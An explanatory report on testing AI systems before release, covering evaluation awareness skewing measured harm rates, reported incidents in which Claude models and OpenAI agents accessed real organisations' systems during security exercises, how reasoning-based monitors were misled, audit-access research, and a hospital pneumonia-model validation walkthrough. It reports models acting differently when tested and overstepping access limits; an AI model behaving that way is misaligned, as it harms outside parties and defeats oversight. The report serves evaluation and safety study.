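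In the June 2026 system card reporting its tests of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded as significant, and says the model does not always put either into words. *Section 4a*, an outsider's summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that evaluation awareness rose by about 30% compared with Claude Opus 4.6. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because it could mean a rise from 10% to 13% or from 60% to 78%, which would have very different consequences for the test results. The summary also attributes the rise more to the phrasing of refusals than to changes in reasoning.

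Evaluation awareness distorts a test if the model behaves differently when it recognises one. The rate of harmful behaviour that testers observe is

observed rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

where a is the share of tests that the model recognises, r₁ is its rate of harmful behaviour in those tests, and r₀ is the rate when it takes the situation to be real. Suppose a model recognises 800 of 1,000 tests and behaves perfectly in them, but acts harmfully in 10% of situations it takes to be real. Testers will see 20 harmful acts, a rate of 2%, when the rate they should expect after release is 10%.

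Discarding the tests that the model openly identifies as tests only partly corrects the measured rate of harmful acts. If the model recognises 800 tests but its reasoning mentions this in only 400 of them, discarding those 400 leaves 600 tests and the same 20 harmful acts. The measured rate rises to 3.3%, which is still a third of the true rate.

The problem affects every pre-release test that depends on how a model behaves, including the hint test and the paired-context test. Evidence from ordinary use is less affected, but it is available only after release. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk assessment for Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

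### Real systems taken for an exercise

The opposite mistake, treating a real situation as a test, can do direct harm. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. They were told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, and their instructions set no limits on where they could look.

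The July report attributed the incidents mainly to this set-up failure and said that the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic's longer assessment, published in September 2026, added a fourth incident and withdrew part of that explanation. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their stated reasoning. It now describes the models' reasoning as biased towards continuing the task, and their behaviour as reckless.

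The models did not all misread their surroundings in the same way.

| Model | What its reasoning took its surroundings to be | Doubts in its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | Briefly suspected the real internet, then dismissed the idea |
| Internal research model | A sealed copy of the internet containing other competitors' targets | Ran tests and reached the wrong conclusion, but later recognised a real company and stopped |
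| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Almost never questioned whether it had permission |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines belonging to the exercise | Raised the possibility of an unrelated owner in 1% of its reasoning passages |

These misreadings appeared in the reasoning before the harm occurred. At the 81st of about 1,880 actions, Claude Mythos 5's reasoning included signs of the real internet and an acknowledgement that the planned step would be a real attack if the internet were real. Its conclusion was that the internet was probably simulated. The step that affected outside organisations came more than 1,300 actions later. In its July report, Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

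However, a monitor that relied on the reasoning might not have stopped it. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after the event. They caught the other incidents in the test but missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors designed to block harmful actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably.

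Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed the problem either. None had included a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted systems.

### Whether the stated belief explains the behaviour

To test the models' stated beliefs, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident by itself to separate copies of Claude Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning that clearly identified real systems. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% when the evidence was shown by itself and 31% while the model was investigating the question.

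Some of this gap is reasonable. The separate copies saw the evidence without the earlier context, whereas the original model had been told explicitly that it had no internet access. Security exercises also often include realistic details. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that work like paired-context tests, in which the researchers returned to a point in the transcript, changed what the model saw and let it continue.

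| Model and change | Reruns in which it continued |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, no change | about 45% |
| Mythos 5, added signs of a real system | about 45% |
| Mythos 5, explicit statement that the system was live | 0% |
| Opus 4.7, no change | 69% |
| Opus 4.7, added record of a real business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7, added notice forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7, direct instruction forbidding access | 0% |

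The added signs raised the share of reruns in which Claude Mythos 5's reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued just as often. The explicit statement stopped the original plan, but the model still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

Claude Opus 4.7 responded instead to whether it had permission. When the researchers paused it and asked, 89% of the time it said that the company was real, but 75% of the time it said that it had authorisation. It would have passed a test that checked only whether it could tell real systems from simulated ones. Testers therefore need separate pairs for whether a system is real and whether the model may use it.

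Reminders also became less effective after a few turns. When the researchers reminded Claude Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to use, it stopped at once in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read. If it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. A model that passes a paired test at the start of a conversation may therefore fail many steps into a long task, when most of the context is a record of its own earlier actions.

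Anthropic also checked the models' internal activity for doubts they had not stated. Of 234 actions for which Claude Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning, 44 (19%) had internal activity that the autoencoder described as indicating a real environment. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the autoencoder can produce false descriptions.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to a failure in the supply of evaluations, because one outside partner built all four exercises. Anthropic agrees that properly isolated environments would have prevented the harm. But isolation wouldn't have changed how the models treated the evidence, and a model may encounter equally mixed evidence in ordinary work.

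Anthropic has since rebuilt the Claude Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation to test newer models. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so the result can't show whether they would have stopped on a live system.

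## What it takes to run the tests before release

Few organisations can afford to run every test on every model, so they have to decide which to run first, who will do the work and which results would stop a release. Suppose a vendor built the toy pneumonia model in hospital A, which has portable and fixed scanners. Hospital B, which has only portable ones, wants to use it to decide which X-rays its radiologists read first. It could run the tests in this order:

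| Test | Who does it | What they need | What would stop or limit release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the intended use with the proposed one | A manager and a radiologist | The vendor's statement, or written answers on its six lines | The model predicts the wrong quantity, or nobody has evidence for this decision |
| 2. Compare local patients with the original ones | A data analyst | The model's outputs for both groups, without diagnoses | Nothing by itself, but a difference shows which groups to test separately |
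| 3. Run the model in silent mode | The analyst, and doctors who can't see its output | Local diagnoses | The model misses too many ill patients in any group |
| 4. Look for cues that shouldn't count, and change them | The analyst and a radiologist | Permission to query the model freely, and baselines from both hospitals | Changing the type of scanner changes the verdict |
| 5. Check that explanations are faithful | The analyst | More queries, and several fill-in values | The explanations do no better than random ones, so staff shouldn't see them |
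| 6. Review randomly drawn cases | Radiologists | About ten minutes a case | Reviewers find more faults than the hospital's limit allows |

The analyst compares the two uses first because this takes little work and can end the project in an afternoon. The comparison also determines what counts as a fault, since a cue that is improper for diagnosis may be acceptable for predicting how long a patient will stay. The analyst then compares the patients to find out which groups need enough diagnoses of their own. Silent mode is slow because the hospital has to wait for those diagnoses, so the analyst can search for cues in the meantime.

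The hospital should check whether the model relies on misleading cues, even if the model does well in silent mode. A model that detects chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs would also do well in silent mode, but it would miss collapsed lungs in patients who haven't been treated yet.

The vendor can help with the work, but it wants to sell the model. Hospital B should choose the cases and keep control of the diagnoses, much as American supervisors expect banks to check the models they buy. Someone who neither built nor chose the model should make the final decision.

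For a language model that drafts discharge summaries, the order can stay the same. Hint tests and paired-context tests would replace the search for visual cues, and reviewers would compare each draft with the patient's notes. The notes should come from ordinary clinical work, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

### Release, restricted use or refusal

Suppose the vendor's software flags any patient whose output is above 0.45. The toy model gives 0.5 to a patient with clear lungs and a portable scan, so the software would flag everyone in hospital B. If 300 of 1,000 patients there have pneumonia, it would flag all 300 but also the 700 without it, so the flags would be useless for deciding whose X-ray to read first. Running the software in silent mode would quickly reveal the problem. Changing the scanner type in the input would then reveal the cause,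 which is that at this threshold only the scanner type determines whether a patient is flagged.

The hospital could raise the threshold to 0.7. All its patients have portable scans, so the output is 0.9 for those with an opacity and 0.5 for the rest. If 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones have an opacity, the model would flag 380 patients, 240 of them ill. It would miss 60 ill patients, but radiologists would still read their X-rays later in the day, and the hospital might accept that delay.

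This release would be restricted to one decision, portable scans, and a threshold of 0.7. The hospital should build the restriction into its software instead of relying on staff to remember it. If the hospital later bought a fixed scanner, every patient with an opacity on a fixed scan would get an output of 0.4, below the threshold, and the model would miss them all.

If a manager proposed sending home everyone the model doesn't flag, the hospital should refuse. The model would perform exactly as before, but 60 people with pneumonia would go home without anyone reading their X-rays. Releasing the model without special restrictions would be reasonable only if it missed few ill patients in every group the hospital treats, and changing the scanner hardly ever changed its result.

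A new threshold may not work as well for a real network, because a shortcut can raise some patients' outputs more than others. The vendor may have to retrain the model, and the hospital would then have to repeat the tests on the new version.

### What 300 cases can show

Reviewing individual cases takes a lot of expert time. The radiologists first need to agree on what they will count as a fault, such as a verdict that changes when the analyst replaces a side marker. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of finding no faults in n randomly drawn cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

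p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A hospital that finds no faults in 300 random cases can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. At ten minutes a case, the review takes 50 hours.

| Cases reviewed, with no faults | Fault rate is probably below | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 5 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 hours |

A single fault among the 300 cases would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every fault. If they notice only half, finding none in 300 cases shows only that the true rate is below about 2%. Having two radiologists review each case separately would catch more faults but take 100 hours.

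The limit applies only to the pool of cases the hospital sampled from, taken as a whole. If 2% of the scans in the pool are portable, a random sample of 300 will contain about six. Finding no faults in six cases is compatible with a fault rate of up to 39% among portable scans. To get the 1% limit for portable and fixed scans separately, the hospital would need 300 of each, which would take 100 hours to review.

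If the sample includes no cases from a setting, n is zero and the chance of finding no faults there is (1 − p)⁰, which is 1 whatever the fault rate. Even if every portable scan in hospital B produced a fault, 300 fixed scans from hospital A could all be clean. More cases from hospital A would not reveal the faults in hospital B, however many experts reviewed them.

### How much access an auditor needs

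Hospital B will probably be able to query the model but not to see its weights. Whether this is enough depends on what it wants to find out. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how three resources affect an audit. They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to do the auditor's job, then varied what each probe had to work with:

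- *Access* began with the audited model's final answer. The next level added its raw scores or word probabilities, and further levels added the activity of its hidden layers, starting near the output.
- *Data* was the number of queries to the model, or of its replies, that the auditor could use.
- *Computing power* was the number of parameters in the probe.

The researchers ran each combination 64 times on three tasks.

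| Audit task | Models audited | Data | Parameters in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect answers that the developer has manipulated | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 replies per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

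Data and computing power mattered most for estimating the gap between groups, a common measure of fairness. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, and larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. A hospital that wants to know whether a model flags men more often than women should ask for more queries before asking for the weights.

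In the manipulated-answer task, a dishonest developer receives one input but runs the model on another and reports that answer. For example, a vendor asked about a portable scan might return the model's output for a similar patient's fixed scan. The researchers chose substitutes that resembled the original input and produced the opposite verdict with similar confidence.

A probe that saw only the verdicts had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, however much data or computing power it had. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, seeing the raw score added 0.08 to the AUC, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The resulting average was about 0.69, still far from reliable detection. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. If hospital B could run the model on its own computers, the vendor could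 not substitute answers in this way.

For lie detection, the researchers used existing conversations in which a language model had been instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 replies and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 replies and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 replies and one hidden layer.

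Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes trade one resource for another. A company that won't reveal its model's internal activity might offer thousands of extra replies instead. The figures for lies support this conclusion, but the figures for manipulated answers show that the trade can fail completely.

The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. Even with full access and the most data, their average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the detectors for two of the language models did no better than guessing. Extra training data tended to make this problem slightly worse, perhaps because it fitted the detectors more closely to the original kind of lie.

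These numbers are rough guides. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs, and the charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes the probes look better than they would in a typical run. But Goyal and colleagues point out that a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources.

### Three researchers at OpenAI

Real auditors may not get to choose any of these resources. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

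The investigators' own account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), confirms all of these points and adds some that favour OpenAI. The investigation was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. It gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI told them that it had shut down the main model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

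The agreed questions still left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were effective. METR also says it was aware that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The records were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement was worse than a person's. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, as calling this analysis "very credulous", because the hacking agents' reasoning often swayed the agents analysing it. METR had plenty of data and computing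 power, but not enough human time. It thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

This investigation followed an attack, but an auditor working before release also depends on the developer's consent. A hospital has more bargaining power before it signs a contract than afterwards. It can require the vendor to allow a stated number of queries, supply the outputs for the original patients, announce each new version, and let the hospital publish its findings.

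### Pass marks and reports

There is no agreed score for deciding whether an explanation is faithful enough for a model to be released. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, an undated commentary based on studies from 2020, said that most ways of evaluating explanations took a lot of computation or measured only part of what makes an explanation good, and it called for standard measures. Researchers have since proposed many, but their results depend on how the test is set up. A deletion score varies with the model and the value used to replace deleted inputs, and how often a language model mentions the hints it used varies with how the tester words them, so the same pass mark could be easy for one model to meet and impossible for another.

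The acceptable number of errors also depends on the decision. Missing 60 ill patients in 1,000 might be tolerable if a radiologist will read their X-rays within hours, but not if they are being sent home. Hospital B therefore has to choose its own limits. It might require the model to flag at least 75% of ill patients in every group, and require that no more than 1% of verdicts change when the scanner does. It should write these limits down before it sees any results, so that the results can't influence its choice.

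A standard reporting form would at least let readers see what was measured. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a card that combines information about the model, the test and how the test was run, with a full description of each score. For a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on a mathematics test called MATH, the card would show that the figure is accuracy on the advanced questions of a version called MATH-500. The card also flags missing settings and conflicting results, and records whether the developer or an outsider reported the score.

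Reuel and colleagues applied the form to more than 101,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases.

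The cards could help hospital B ask better questions about a vendor's claim of 95% accuracy, such as which patients and what threshold it refers to. But Reuel and colleagues let developers leave fields blank so that more people will use the form. Even a complete card wouldn't show whether 95% was good enough.

Another proposal is to package evidence from inside a model as a list of items that an audit report can cite. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested whether this improves written reports. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote 600 reports on 60 passages of AI policy. The passages and instructions stayed the same across ten different packages of evidence. Some packages contained notes on the text, some contained readings of another small model's internal activity, and some contained both. Reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5, and higher scores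 are better in every column except the last.

| Evidence supplied | Correct | Supported by the passage | Useful | Misuses evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Internal evidence alone made the reports worse, though they cited 10.1 items on average, compared with 3.9 for reports based on notes. Combining the internal evidence with the notes made the reports slightly more useful than the notes alone did, but it also increased the misuse of evidence in all 60 cases. The combination contained about 23 items on average, compared with about 3 in the notes and 20 in the internal evidence, so the small gain doesn't prove that mixing the two helped.

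Yoo then gave the auditor internal evidence from a different passage. The reports still cited an average of 9.7 items, almost as many as before. Of the 60 reports, 39 were largely correct about the policy but seriously misused the irrelevant evidence, and only three of those warned that the evidence was weak. The reports could still be correct because the auditor could also read the correct passage. A stronger language model might do better, but the check is worth copying. A hospital could put another patient's saliency map into a few case files and see whether the final report cites it as support.

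### Whether release should depend on an explanation

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that evidence about a model's internal workings is valuable but shouldn't be the deciding condition for release. People let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think, because examinations, supervision, records of results, legal liability and the power to withdraw a licence give them other grounds for trust.

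They also argue that understanding a model doesn't necessarily let anyone control it. They cite a medical experiment by Basu and colleagues, which found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well the researchers could detect information about hazards inside a model and how well the model's output reflected it.

Konrad and colleagues would authorise a particular use instead of a model in general. They list six requirements:

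- a defined area of use
- a way to check outputs
- monitoring after release
- a named person or organisation responsible
- a way for people to challenge decisions
- conditions for withdrawing the model

Each requirement scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if it is not, and the overall result is the lowest score:

VC(d) = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

Here d is the proposed use and v₁ to v₆ are the scores. A model with excellent accuracy but no monitoring plan gets 0, and the organisation should not release it for that use. The rule prevents a strong result in one area from hiding a gap in another. It would block many current products. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which only 62 of 692 FDA-approved AI medical devices (9%) had a prospective study for monitoring after release. The review examined the devices' documents, so some manufacturers may have monitored their products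 without reporting it there.

In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that regulators should put more weight on validation, meaning tests of whether a system's outputs are reliable and consistent, because explaining a complex model can be expensive or reduce its accuracy. A reliable diagnostic tool can help patients even if its workings can't be explained, and a clear explanation can lead people to trust an unreliable tool. The two authors concede that validation must not become an excuse for secrecy, and that developers should provide explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant.

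The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models people can read instead of attaching explanations to models people can't read. This removes the risk that an explanation misdescribes the model. Readable models need not be less accurate, as Caruana and colleagues found with pneumonia data, but they are much harder to build for raw X-ray pixels.

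In a 2024 paper, Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits and that auditors need white-box access. As Yoo summarises the argument, auditors who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs can miss information they need to test its developer's claims. Goyal and colleagues mention a supporting experiment in which a team with a language model's weights and training data found an objective that researchers had hidden in it, while a team that could only query the model did not. Konrad and colleagues accept that internal evidence may be the most direct sign of a deceptive objective, but they reject requiring it for every release.

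A misapplied model is a hard test for all four positions. For example, the pneumonia model with the asthma rule suits an insurer predicting deaths under usual care, but not a hospital deciding whom to send home.

Validating the model's predictions would not catch this misuse, because the model would pass at any hospital that gave patients with asthma the same intensive care as before. A regulator that certified the model as valid would be certifying it for the insurer's question. Validation would have to test the decision itself, by comparing outcomes for similar patients who go home and who stay.

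Konrad and colleagues' rule does better, because permission to predict deaths for an insurer wouldn't cover sending patients home. But it depends on the hospital declaring its new use honestly. Konrad and colleagues suggest measuring the share of queries within the authorised area. That measure could miss the change completely, because the insurer and the hospital might submit identical patient records and differ only in what they do with the answers.

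A doctor could see the asthma rule in a readable model, but to see the problem with it, the doctor would also have to know that the hospital planned to send low-risk patients home. Readability would help less with the algorithm that used medical spending to select patients for extra care. Every weight in a readable version might look sensible for predicting spending, so a reader would spot the fault only by asking what the model predicted.

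Auditors with white-box access have the same difficulty. They might find the asthma pattern inside a neural network, though with more work and less certainty than a doctor reading a graph. They couldn't learn from the weights who would use the model or for what. Access to the developer's records might be more useful, since they could show that the training data came from patients who had received the usual care.

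Testers need a written statement of intended use whichever of these approaches they take, and even with one, some approaches work less well than others. A hospital can safely validate its X-ray reading queue, because radiologists will look at every X-ray anyway. Validating a plan to send patients with asthma home would be unsafe, because the hospital would learn that the plan was wrong only when patients died. The case for requiring an explanation before release is strongest for decisions like this, where waiting for outcomes would mean allowing the harm.
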